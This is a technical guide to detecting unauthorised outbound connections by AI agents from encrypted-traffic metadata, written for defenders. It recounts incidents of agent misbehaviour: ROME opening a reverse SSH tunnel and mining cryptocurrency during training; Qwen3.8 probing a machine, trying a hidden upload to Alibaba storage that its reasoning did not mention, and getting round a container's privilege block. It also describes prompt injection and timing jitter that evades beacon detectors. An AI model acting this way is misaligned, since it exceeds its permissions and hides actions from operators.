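# Detecting covert outbound connections from AI agents in encrypted traffic: what command-and-control detection offers

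## What a network observer sees when an agent's traffic is encrypted

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running commands, and tools carry them out. The harness is the developer's program that sends the model its requests, runs the tools and keeps logs. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so even an agent that only edits local files has to keep opening outbound connections. Security staff use the term "egress" for traffic that leaves a machine or network.

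Most of an agent's outbound traffic is traffic its operator wants, but some may not be. A web page can contain text that the model wrongly treats as instructions, leading the agent to post a private file to a stranger's server. A package that the agent installs can contain code that contacts the package's author. A covert outbound channel is a transfer or connection like these that the operator did not authorise and is not told about. TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts nearly all of an agent's traffic, whether wanted or not. A network observer without the keys can read only the encrypted traffic's metadata: which machine connected where, when, and how much data moved. Defenders have used such metadata to detect malware for years.

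### One episode on the wire

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a program for a new release of a library. One run of an agent on one task, from prompt to final answer, is an episode. A sensor at the edge of the office network copies every packet and holds no keys. The episode might go like this:

1. The harness sends the prompt, with descriptions of the available tools, to the model provider. The sensor records a connection to one of the provider's addresses, a burst of data going out, a pause while the model works, and then a run of small packets coming back.
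2. The model's reply calls for the library's release notes. The machine looks up the documentation site in DNS, the system that turns names into numeric addresses. Unless the machine encrypts its lookups, the sensor records the name.
3. The agent's fetch tool connects to that address and downloads the page: a small request out, a much larger response in.
4. The agent runs a package installer, which looks up a package registry and downloads several files, perhaps from hosts that neither the developer nor the model ever named.
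5. The harness calls the model again. This upload is larger than the first, because it usually carries the whole conversation so far, with the page and the installer's output added.

Network tools record traffic as flows. A flow summarises all the packets exchanged between two endpoints on one connection by their addresses, times, counts and sizes. For example, a flow might record a 3-second connection from an office laptop to port 443 on a documentation server, starting at 14:02:11, with 2 kilobytes sent and 410 kilobytes received.

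In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) captured every packet from 3,114 agent episodes and collected 276,417 network flows, or about 89 per episode. The average was about 40 flows when the agents wrote code and analysed data, and about 220 when they operated applications. In one run of the coding agent Claude Code, bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step, so the pace of the work was visible despite the encryption.

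A sensor on the agent's own network cannot detect which sites a provider contacts on the agent's behalf. In the same run, when the agent fetched a page, the capture showed a name lookup and a download from the site. When the agent searched the web, the capture showed mostly traffic with the model's servers, because Claude Code delegates the search to them.

### What TLS hides and what it leaves in the open

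A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The client sends a ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods it supports and normally names the server it is trying to reach. The server replies with a ServerHello, and both sides use the two messages to derive their keys. Version 1.3, currently specified in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), encrypts everything after the ServerHello. Version 1.2 left more of the handshake readable, including the certificate that the server uses to prove its identity.

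| Part of the connection | What an observer without keys can read |
|---|---|
| IP addresses and ports | All of it |
| Name of the server | Readable in the ClientHello, unless the client encrypts that too |
| Other ClientHello settings | Mostly readable; they yield a TLS fingerprint, a short code that tends to identify the client software |
| Server's certificate | Readable in TLS 1.2, hidden in TLS 1.3 |
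| Full web address, including the page and any search terms | Only the server's name |
| Headers, including cookies and access keys | Nothing |
| Prompts, replies, files | Nothing except their approximate length |
| Packet sizes, directions and times; byte totals | All of it |

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) shows how much the information hidden by encryption matters for monitoring agents. Sohail generated traffic in the style of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents call remote tools. Without decryption, his sensors logged handshakes, IP addresses, ports and flow measurements. When a proxy decrypted the same kind of traffic, they logged the name of each operation and its parameters, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths. The log of decrypted traffic would be much more useful to an operator looking for a stolen file, but collecting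 it intrudes more on privacy and requires access to keys.

The server name is sent unencrypted because many sites share one IP address, and the server has to know which site the client wants before it can present the right certificate. This is often the most useful field in the connection for an observer, since the address alone may identify only a hosting company with thousands of customers. However, the client fills in the name and can enter a false one. A passive observer could compare the name with the server's certificate under TLS 1.2, but not under TLS 1.3, which encrypts the certificate.

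An observer can see data sizes because hiding them slows communication and adds traffic. According to the standard, "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Applications may pad their messages, but Rescorla warns that robust defences of this sort add both delay and traffic.

Packet lengths can reveal a lot about a language model's encrypted replies. Chat services often stream replies as they are generated, so the sizes of the encrypted packets track the lengths of the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used these sizes to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. Agent traffic also varies with the task. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that teams of agents produced distinct packet counts, sizes, bursts and timing for different kinds of task, even though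 they all used the same small model.

Such patterns are much stronger evidence of what kind of work is going on than of whether anyone approved it. A two-megabyte upload to a file-sharing site has the same size and shape whether the developer requested it or a malicious web page triggered it.

### Encrypted Client Hello

The server name may not stay readable. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a way to hide the name from observers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9849 in March 2026. A hosting provider publishes a public key, normally in DNS. The client writes two ClientHello messages. The inner one contains the true server name, and the client encrypts it with the provider's key. The outer one contains a harmless name and carries the encrypted inner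 one. The provider decrypts the inner message and completes the handshake for the right site. An observer can tell which provider the client contacted, but not which of the sites behind that provider it wanted.

Even with ECH, an observer can learn a site's name from an unencrypted DNS lookup or from an IP address that serves only one site, as Rescorla and colleagues point out. The standard also lets clients that have no key for a site send a dummy ECH field filled with random data, so that networks cannot easily single out the real ones. The presence of the field is therefore weak evidence that a client is actually using ECH.

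Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025) reports that 0.06% of connections used ECH between January and March 2025. Corrata sells phone security software, and its figure covers only iOS and Android devices in companies. Multiplying the share of websites that supported ECH by the share of clients that did gives an expected figure of 2%. Actual use was lower because the supporting sites, nearly all of which used Cloudflare's infrastructure, were seldom among the most popular.

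Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues made a second measurement in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, using Firefox data from April to September 2025. They counted roughly 180 million genuine ECH handshakes a day and more than 60 billion with the dummy field, or over 300 dummies for each real one. Of the 13.4 million domains they scanned, 8.2% offered ECH in February 2025.

Neither population looks much like a server running agents, and both measurements predate the finished standard. For agents, the software library probably matters more than the browser. OpenSSL, which Python and many command-line tools use, had no ECH support in early 2026 according to Hajda and colleagues, although the Go language's own library did. As the standard mentions, an operator can also switch ECH off by policy on machines it manages, but this works only for programs that follow the policy. A hostile program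 can include its own TLS library with the provider's key built in, so it needs neither the operator's settings nor a DNS lookup to get the key. A monitor for agents can therefore use the server name today, but should still work, if less well, when the name is missing.

### Why defenders turned to metadata

The available methods come from efforts to detect command and control (C2), the connection malware uses to receive orders from its operator and send back data. For example, malware on an infected laptop contacts the attacker's server, receives an order to list the files in a folder, and sends back the list.

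*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an implant communicates with its server in Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised break-in tests that criminals and state-backed groups also use. The implant, which runs on the victim's machine, contacts the server at an interval set by the attacker to check for commands. The server replies with commands, or with a stock answer if there are none. After carrying out a command, the implant sends the result in a separate request, which the server may acknowledge. Repeated contact with the same destination at regular or nearly regular intervals is called beaconing. For example, an implant might connect every 60 seconds, give or take a random few seconds that the attacker adds to make the pattern less regular.

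Defenders used to catch much command-and-control traffic by searching packets for known strings, but encryption defeats that search. Among malware samples collected by the network-equipment maker Cisco, the share using TLS rose from 2.21% in August 2015 to 21.44% in May 2017. Even then, only 4.45% of samples used TLS and made no unencrypted web connections, so most samples that used TLS also sent some traffic that defenders could read.

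That reassurance probably no longer holds. WatchGuard's *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026) reports that 96% of blocked malware arrived over TLS in the second half of 2025. This figure comes from a single security vendor. It measures how malware was delivered, so it does not continue Cisco's series, which counted the malware's own connections.

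Cisco's researchers studied what TLS leaves visible. In one example, they compared a Google search with a connection by bestafera, a malware family that records keystrokes and steals data. In the search, a small request went out and a large response came back. The infected machine began uploading straight after the handshake, and after a pause the server sent a scheduled command. An observer could also see that the server had signed its own certificate, a clue that TLS 1.3 would now hide.

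Applying this to agents takes some care. A long upload followed by a pause and a short reply is suspicious in web browser traffic, but an ordinary call to a language model looks much the same.

### How to score a detector

Any method of classifying encrypted traffic will miss some malicious activity and flag some harmless activity. Li and colleagues tested 13 traffic classifiers on 209 agent episodes, of which 20 were malicious and 189 harmless. The malicious agents were attacking a website, writing malicious code or trying to escape a sandbox, none of which is quite the same as using a covert channel. One classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, which other researchers had designed to recognise websites in encrypted traffic, flagged 17 of the malicious episodes and missed 3. It also flagged 2 of the harmless ones.

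- Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. Here it is 17 out of 20, or 85%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 2 out of 189, or 1.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 17 out of 19, or 89%.

Accuracy, the share of all items a detector gets right, can be very misleading. FlowLens, another of the 13, caught only 4 of the 20 malicious episodes but still scored 92.3%, because it raised no false alarms and most of the test episodes were harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 90.4%.

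### The question, and three families of test

An operator who cannot or will not decrypt an agent's traffic must look in the metadata for connections the agent should not be making. Malware detection relies on automated, repetitive connections standing out against people's browsing, but an agent's permitted traffic is automated too. The agent returns to the same model provider all day, uploads a lot of data, and visits sites that nobody on the network has visited before. However, the operator controls the agent's harness, and so can know far more about what the traffic should be than a company knows about its employees' browsing.

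*Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) names three sources of signal that survive encryption: packet sizes and timing, the readable part of the handshake, and periodic callbacks. The first two both describe an individual connection, so they form one family of tests. Periodic callbacks form a second, and other work adds a third based on what happens around the connection.

Timing tests look for beaconing. They take all the connections between one machine and one destination and measure how regular the gaps are.

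Context tests evaluate a flow using earlier name lookups, the host's other connections, and which other machines contact the destination. A connection is suspicious if no other machine in the company has ever contacted the server and the host reached it without a name lookup. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (2025) takes this approach to detecting malware from advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, patient attackers who target a few victims and avoid drawing attention.

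Single-flow tests classify each connection on its own, using its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the sequence of packet sizes and the settings in its ClientHello. They don't need repeated contact, so unlike tests for regular timing, they can work on a channel that opens once, sends its data and does not reopen. Context tests can also catch such a channel.

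## Decide what to detect and where to place the sensor

The tests worth running depend on how the unwanted connection arises. It can arise in at least four ways, and each leaves different traces on the network and in the harness's logs.

### Four cases

The first possibility is malware on the agent's host, the machine where the harness and its tools run. The malware may have arrived in a package the agent installed, or it may be unrelated to the agent. It opens connections from its own process and on its own schedule. It may contact its server when no episode is in progress, and the harness will have no record of the connection. Its traffic most closely matches the command-and-control traffic that existing methods look for, although malware that relays its orders through an AI service is harder to pick out on a machine that contacts such services all day.

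An agent may also follow instructions hidden in something it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose a coding agent opens a bug report with an instruction, written in white text on a white background, to send the project's configuration file to a certain address. The agent's own tools make the connection, so the process and the TLS fingerprint may be the same as for a permitted download. The harness logs the command, and the address appears in the text the agent has just read. On the network, the most likely sign is a single upload to a new destination soon after a download.

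Sometimes an agent opens a connection without instructions from its operator or from anything it read. The harness usually logs the tool call in this case too, but the destination does not come from the prompt or earlier tool results. Both incidents described below are of this kind.

Finally, data may leave through a service that the operator has approved. An agent with permission to upload code to GitHub might put a file of passwords in a public repository. The destination, the process and the fingerprint would all look normal. A very large upload might stand out, but a password file is only a few kilobytes. Metadata is little help here, so the operator will usually need the harness's logs, the decrypted content or the service's audit records.

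One attack can involve several of these cases. An attacker might use hidden instructions to get an agent to install malware or leak a file through GitHub. An operator choosing a test should therefore consider how the data would leave, as well as who might want it.

### ROME: a firewall alert during training

ROME is an open-source agent model that a team at Alibaba built for programming and other work in a terminal. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, says that training ended with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task by running commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The training software then scored the attempt and adjusted the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The software that manages the sandboxes can run tens of thousands at once.

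Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing for resources on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured outbound filter or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

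The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system measurements and its records of the training episodes. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs contained the tool calls and commands that had led to the traffic. The agent had no instructions in its prompts to take these actions and did not need them to complete its tasks.

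In one case, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. SSH is a protocol for encrypted remote logins. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network opens the connection, and a computer at the other end can then use it to reach back in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not stop this. The agent also used some of the training servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team considers both behaviors side effects of letting the model use tools freely during reinforcement learning.

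These events took place during training, not deployment. A model in training produces many behaviours that later training may remove, and the team later trained ROME on examples of safe conduct in risky situations. The account gives no count of violations or affected episodes, so it can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would do such things.

The firewall flagged the traffic because it broke a security policy. A test for regular contact would probably have had trouble detecting the violations, which came and went without a pattern, although a mining program may well exchange data with its server steadily while it runs. A monitor that inspected only HTTPS could have missed the tunnel, since an SSH connection has no ClientHello. The firewall could identify the servers but not the episodes, and the team could link the two only because it had kept detailed records of both.

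Keeping records is not enough if nobody checks them. Anthropic has investigated incidents in which its Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet during evaluations. According to Sophos, a security company, the earliest incident dated from April 2026, and Anthropic found it only when it reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI made a similar disclosure.

### Qwen3.8: calls to Alibaba Cloud

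Qwen3.8 is a family of Alibaba models, several of which anyone can download and run. From mid-September 2026, people using them as agents noticed requests to an Alibaba Cloud host that did not appear anywhere in their tasks. On 26 October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* described a more alarming case. Cohere is a Canadian AI company that Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) describes as a rival of Alibaba.

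Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the DNS settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The sandbox had no route to the internet, so no data got out.

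Cohere observed this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean rerun of the same prompt produced a correct detection rule. Constantin reports that Cohere still expected up to 100 such calls a week at a service whose agents take 10 million turns a week.

To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them pointed to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files on a client's behalf. These figures measure how the model finishes a command that someone else has started, so they are a poor guide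 to how often it would start one itself.

Several other groups went looking for the same behaviour:

- Vals AI, which evaluates models, searched its stored records for the Alibaba host. It found requests to the proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models.
- The security company Zenity repeated the test with half-written commands, this time with 93,000 completions. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of the 31,000 from Qwen3.8-27B, or 0.8%, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models.
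- The research site sai.science reran the models as agents in a sandbox. Five of 20 runs with Flash-Next and three of 20 with the 27B model produced made-up web addresses, a few of them on the Alibaba host. It saw no uploads in 170 runs.

The newsletter forumai found a far higher rate by provoking the behaviour. It ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and faked a 403, the code a web server sends when it refuses access to a page. The model then tried to reach the Alibaba proxy in 74 of the runs (14.5%).

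The newsletter's result is compatible with Cohere's figure of less than one in 100,000 because the two measured different things. Cohere's figure is for an attempted upload by Flash-Next, as a share of individual calls in its evaluations. The newsletter tested a different model, staged a refusal in each run, and counted the runs in which the model tried to fetch a page through a proxy. An operator whose agents often meet refusals should probably expect stray requests more often than Cohere's figure suggests, but neither number measures the rate in ordinary use.

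#### Intent or training artefact

Somebody at Alibaba may have trained the models to contact the company's servers. In support of this, the destination belongs to the developer's own group, the model surveyed the machine before attempting the upload, and nothing in its reasoning indicated that it would do so. Alternatively, the models may have seen the addresses many times while practising with tools during training, and now reproduce them when they need a web address and do not have one.

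Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by TechCrunch thought a training quirk more likely than espionage. Cohere says it cannot tell which explanation is right. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered press enquiries by 27 October and that the model had been downloaded more than three million times.

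The later measurements favour the training explanation. The invented addresses contain dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning. All 74 addresses in forumai's experiment followed a single memorised template, and none included any of the page the model was trying to read, which would be strange if the requests were meant to steal data. In a test by the blog int8, four models each completed 100,000 download commands. One of them, the older Qwen3.5-9B, produced an OpenAI address about as often as an Alibaba one, and Alibaba had no obvious reason to plant an OpenAI address.

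But this evidence is mostly about stray download requests, and the attempted upload is harder to explain away. The 170 runs without an upload are weak evidence, because an event as rare as the one Cohere reported could easily fail to appear in such a small sample. Only the laboratory that trained the models can settle the question.

A network monitor does not need the answer, since the operator did not authorise the connection in either case. Even a request that carries no file gives the host the machine's address and the time of the request. If the host began to reply, it could also send the agent instructions.

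#### What the reasoning left out

Reading the model's written reasoning, as some developers do to monitor agents, would not have caught these calls. The reasoning contained no reference to Alibaba or the storage bucket in any of the 74 runs. It included a plan to try a cache in about 30 runs, a mirror site in about 30, and some kind of proxy in ten. The address appeared only in the tool call.

In the newsletter's next experiment, switching off the neurons behind the behaviour while the model was reasoning made no clear difference, and 17 of 128 runs still called the proxy. Switching them off as the model wrote the address cut the calls to zero. This suggests that the destination is determined only as the model writes the command. If so, reading its plans more closely would not help. A network sensor would at least have recorded an attempt to contact an unfamiliar host.

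The same 512 runs also include a case where the model's reasoning is a better source than network traffic. The model tried 47 times to send the full address of the page it was reading to Jina's reader, a public service that fetches web pages for agents, and in 42 of these cases it first named the service in its reasoning. A full web address can contain search terms or a link to a private document, so these requests could reveal more than the calls to Alibaba. But many operators would have approved the service, and a network sensor would then record only an ordinary connection to a permitted destination.

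### Where to put the sensor

The table compares four places to observe a connection leaving an agent's machine, assuming that nobody decrypts the traffic.

| Position | What it records | What it can attribute traffic to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Addresses, readable server names, sizes and times for all machines | A machine, or a group of machines that share an address | The process and the episode; traffic that stays inside the network |
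| Host | Which process opened each connection, and which process started that one | A process, and often a single tool call | Anything hidden by an intruder with administrator rights |
| One network namespace per episode | Every packet entering or leaving the episode's environment | An episode | Malware elsewhere on the host; the exact process |
| Egress proxy | The host and port requested, sizes and times | An episode, if each has its own login | Connections that go around the proxy; the exact process |

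A sensor at the network edge is the easiest to install, and it covers agents that the security team does not know about, but it makes it hard to tell which episode made a connection. If 50 episodes run at once on one server, each lasting ten minutes and opening 89 connections (the average in the traffic that Li and colleagues captured), the server opens about seven connections a second. If the firewall and harness clocks may differ by up to two seconds either way, an alert could match about 30 connections from many different episodes. Matching by time can still work if the violations recur, as they did with ROME, but it is much less dependable when an agent makes only one unwanted connection.

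A sensor on the host can use operating system data to record the process behind each new connection, its command line and its parent process. If the download program curl contacts an unfamiliar server, the operator may be able to trace the connection back through the shell to a particular tool call. If malware makes the connection, the operator may instead trace it to a program that the harness never started. This is the most direct way to distinguish an agent's connections from those of malware, and the same records can help find agents that employees run without permission. Tracing is harder when one long-running program, such as a shared browser, serves several episodes.

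Programs with administrator rights can also disable a host sensor or tamper with its records, so the sensor should run outside the environment that the agent controls. Constantin reports that in a separate offline test by Cohere, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried an action that required administrator rights. When the container blocked it, the model used a Linux workaround to get a form of those rights.

A sensor in the agent's web-fetching tool would miss any transfer that an agent with shell access starts from the command line, which is how Cohere's model attempted its upload. Such a sensor could record the full address before encryption, but only for requests made through the tool.

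A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses and routes. Containers normally use one already. If the harness starts each episode in a new namespace, all traffic crossing its boundary belongs to that episode, so the operator does not have to match timestamps to attribute it. The sensor can sit on the host's side of the boundary, out of the agent's reach. If the harness runs outside the namespace, the capture also excludes its calls to the model. This removes a large amount of legitimate traffic and makes the rest easier to judge.

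An egress proxy is a server through which the operator sends all outbound connections. The client typically sends the proxy a host's name and then sets up encryption with that host through the proxy, so the proxy receives the name even when Encrypted Client Hello hides it from other observers. The proxy can also reject the request. ROME's training system includes a component of this sort, called Rocklet, which controls outbound access from the sandboxes, and the system can give each sandbox its own network policy.

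A proxy works as a sensor only if a firewall blocks every other way out, because malware can ignore the proxy settings. A proxy also changes what other sensors record. At the network edge, proxied connections all appear to come from the proxy. The proxy usually makes the DNS lookups too, so simply searching for connections with no earlier lookup by the agent's machine would flag nearly all of them.

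None of these positions covers traffic beyond the first destination. If an agent uses a tool on somebody else's server, that server can pass the data on to anyone, and the operator's sensors will show only the connection to the tool.

For agents that run on the operator's own servers, the best starting point is probably one namespace per episode, plus process records from the host to deal with malware. On a developer's laptop, where the agent shares the machine with a browser and an email program, the host sensor matters more. An edge sensor is useful in both settings because an intruder who takes over the host cannot alter the edge sensor's records.

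Wherever the sensor is, it should log failed connections as well as successful ones. Cohere and forumai both blocked network access, so they observed only attempts. In a sandbox with no route out, an attempt may leave only an unanswered DNS lookup or a first packet with no reply. In that case the client never sends a ClientHello, so software that records only completed TLS handshakes would log nothing.

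Sensors and filters can also stop working without anyone noticing. The developer of a tool that blocks Qwen's calls to Alibaba recorded that the blocking had silently switched off for a period and a request got out. One precaution is to run a small program that contacts a harmless test address every few minutes, and to alert the operator whenever the sensor fails to log a contact.

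## Test for regular timing

A test for beaconing uses only the addresses and start times of connections, so it works equally well on encrypted traffic. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Group the connections by source and destination. The destination can be a server name where one is readable, or an address and port.
2. Sort each group by start time and list the gaps between successive connections.
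3. Calculate how regular the gaps are, and keep the groups that pass a cut-off.
4. Remove services that are known to be periodic, such as clock synchronisation, and investigate the rest.

Suppose a server contacts the same unfamiliar address at 09:00:00, 09:00:57, 09:02:03, 09:02:56 and 09:04:01. The gaps are 57, 66, 53 and 65 seconds. Their mean is 60.25 seconds and their standard deviation, which measures how much they typically differ from the mean, is 6.3 seconds.

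*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses the mean and standard deviation of the gaps as features for finding botnets, with a low standard deviation indicating a beacon. But a spread of 6 seconds means much less regularity in a program that connects every 10 seconds than in one that connects every hour. Dividing by the mean removes this dependence on scale. The result is the coefficient of variation:

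For gaps d₁ to dₙ with mean m, the coefficient of variation is CV = s / m, where s² = Σ(dᵢ − m)² / (n − 1).

Here the ratio is 6.3 / 60.25, or about 0.10. A perfect timer scores 0. Connections that arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) score about 1.

### Jitter and the choice of cut-off

Attackers add random variation, called jitter, to hide the timer. Active Countermeasures' *Detecting Beacons With Jitter* gives the example of a beacon set to connect once a minute, with each gap varied by up to 50% in either direction. If all gaps within the jitter range are equally likely, their standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12. With ±20% jitter, a 60-second beacon has gaps of 48 to 72 seconds, so the standard deviation is 24 / √12, or 6.9 seconds, and the coefficient of variation is 0.12.

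The table applies a cut-off of 0.20 to several patterns. The gaps for the agent in the fifth row come from the distribution Sohail used to simulate an agent pausing to reason between tool calls.

| Pattern | Coefficient of variation | Flagged at 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 seconds exactly | 0 | Yes |
| 60 seconds ±20% (48 to 72) | 0.12 | Yes |
| 60 seconds, shortened by up to 50% (30 to 60) | 0.19 | Borderline |
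| 60 seconds ±50% (30 to 90) | 0.29 | No |
| Simulated agent, average gap 5 seconds | 0.53 | No |
| Random (Poisson) arrivals | About 1 | No |

The third and fourth rows both describe "50% jitter". Some tools vary the gap in both directions, while *Malicious Overtones* (2019), a paper on detecting data theft by its timing, models jitter that can only shorten it. Anyone comparing detectors by the jitter they tolerate should check which definition each one uses.

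With jitter in both directions, a cut-off of 0.20 catches beacons with jitter of up to about ±35%, and a cut-off of 0.30 extends this to ±50%. Uniform jitter of ±100% gives a coefficient of 0.58, and a cut-off high enough to catch it would also flag the simulated agent's normal work. Elastic's *Network Beaconing*, the documentation for a commercial detector, describes the same trade-off, in which higher limits on variation find more beacons but raise more false alarms. The detector also measures how much the number of bytes varies, since check-ins that bring no commands tend to be the same size.

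A detector also needs a minimum number of connections, because a few randomly timed ones can look regular by chance. Three connections leave only two gaps, and two random gaps pass a cut-off of 0.20 about one time in seven. Ten randomly timed connections would pass roughly once in 75,000 tries. Waiting for more connections delays the alert. Ten connections take nine minutes if a beacon connects every minute and nine days if it connects daily.

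A single interruption can also ruin the score. Take 100 gaps from a perfect 60-second beacon and replace one of them with an hour during which the machine was asleep. The coefficient jumps from 0 to 3.7, far higher than for random traffic. Measures based on the median avoid this, because one extreme value hardly moves it. RITA, a free beacon-hunting tool, uses two of them. One is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a gap from the median gap. The other is Bowley skewness, which measures whether the middle half of the gaps is lopsided:

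Bowley skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the gaps fall.

RITA combines its measures into a score from 0 to 1. It also calculates the skewness and spread of connection sizes, as a lab exercise from Active Countermeasures shows.

Another approach compares the whole distribution of gaps between connections with the one a timer would produce. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) builds a histogram of the gaps for each machine and destination, measures its distance from the histogram of a regular series, and labels the connections automated if the distance is small. The analyst can adjust the method to tolerate outliers and some jitter.

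*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends examining the distribution, because jitter weakens the periodic pattern without removing it. For example, the gaps of the ±50% beacon all fall between 30 and 90 seconds. If connections arrived at random with the same average, 38% of gaps would fall in that range, so 20 consecutive gaps in that range would be very strong evidence of a timer, even though the coefficient of variation is above the cut-off.

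None of this works if the attacker draws the gaps from the same distribution as random arrivals. The 2014 paper called completely randomised timing an open problem, and a test that uses only timing cannot solve it because there is no timer pattern to find. However, longer waits and more jitter make the channel slower and less stable, according to *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*.

### Searching for a period

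The coefficient of variation ignores the order of the gaps, so it can miss some obvious rhythms. Suppose two infected machines share one public address and each contacts the same server every 60 seconds, the second ten seconds after the first. The gaps alternate between 10 and 50 seconds. Their coefficient is 0.67, even though the pattern repeats every minute. Three other methods look for the repetition directly.

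**Autocorrelation** compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. The analyst divides time into equal bins, counts the connections in each (xₙ for bin n, with average x̄), and calculates for each delay of k bins:

r(k) = Σ(xₙ − x̄)(xₙ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₙ − x̄)²

With ten-second bins, a 60-second beacon produces peaks at delays of 6, 12 and 18 bins. So do the two infected machines together.

**The Fourier periodogram** measures how strongly the same counts vary at each frequency f:

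P(f) = (1/N) |Σ xₙ e^(−2πifn)|², where N is the number of bins and f is in cycles per bin.

A beacon sent every 60 seconds produces a peak at 0.0167 hertz and usually further peaks at multiples of that frequency. *Characterising Dependency in Computer Networks using Spectral Coherence* (2017) found a clear peak in network traffic at 0.018 hertz, which it reports as a period of around 57 seconds. The authors could not identify the cause but thought it might be beaconing. Earlier researchers had found the same period in machines connecting to Dropbox, a file-storage service.

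**The Lomb-Scargle periodogram** does the same job for measurements taken at uneven times, so the analyst can work with the connections' actual start times and does not have to choose a bin size. Astronomers use it widely, as VanderPlas notes in *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017). For each frequency, it fits a sine wave to the data by least squares and measures how well the wave fits:

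P(f) = ½ { [Σ yₙ cos 2πf(tₙ − τ)]² / Σ cos² 2πf(tₙ − τ) + [Σ yₙ sin 2πf(tₙ − τ)]² / Σ sin² 2πf(tₙ − τ) }

Here tₙ is the time of a connection and yₙ is a value recorded for it, such as its packet count, minus the average. The time shift τ is set separately for each frequency so that the result does not depend on when the clock started. *Estimating Unknown Cycles in Geophysical data* (2019) adds that if the errors are Gaussian noise, the power follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so an analyst can calculate how often noise alone would produce a peak of a given height.

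Jitter hurts these methods in a different way, because the random errors accumulate if an implant starts each wait when the last one ends. With jitter of ±20% on a 60-second beacon, the typical error is 7 seconds after one gap and 30 seconds, or half a period, after 19 gaps. This drift makes the peaks at long delays fade and those in the periodogram spread out. Shorter windows limit the drift but contain fewer connections. *Malicious Overtones* reports that once jitter exceeds about 25%, its frequency-based detector needs between 10 and 100 connections, depending on the traffic. At one connection a minute, 100 connections take about 100 minutes.

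### Results on botnets

Connections at regular intervals are common on any large network, and most are harmless. In *BAYWATCH*, Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) treated detection mainly as a filtering problem. They applied an eight-step filter to more than 30 billion web-proxy events, collected over five months from a corporate network with over 130,000 devices. The filter repeatedly removed legitimate beaconing, such as software checking for updates, and left a smaller set of suspicious cases for people to investigate. They report that it reliably exposed malicious beacons that other security tools might overlook.

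Oškera, Koumar and colleagues (2025) give more detailed figures in *Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic*. They ran 32 botnet programs, many of them variants of Mirai and Gafgyt, in isolated virtual machines and recorded 1,380 hours of the programs' traffic with their command servers. For harmless traffic they used 194 million flows from CESNET3, a Czech internet provider's network. The resulting dataset, CESNET-CC25, has about one botnet flow for every 1,200 harmless ones.

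Individual botnet flows were hard to recognise because 95% had ten packets or fewer, and some had exactly the same sequence of packet sizes and directions as harmless flows. The team therefore grouped the flows by client, server and service, and divided them into windows of between 5 and 60 minutes. They used the Lomb-Scargle periodogram and a significance test to find the periodic groups. They then calculated 44 statistics for each periodic group and used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to classify the group as botnet or harmless. They trained the classifier on the first 70% of the recording period and tested it on the rest.

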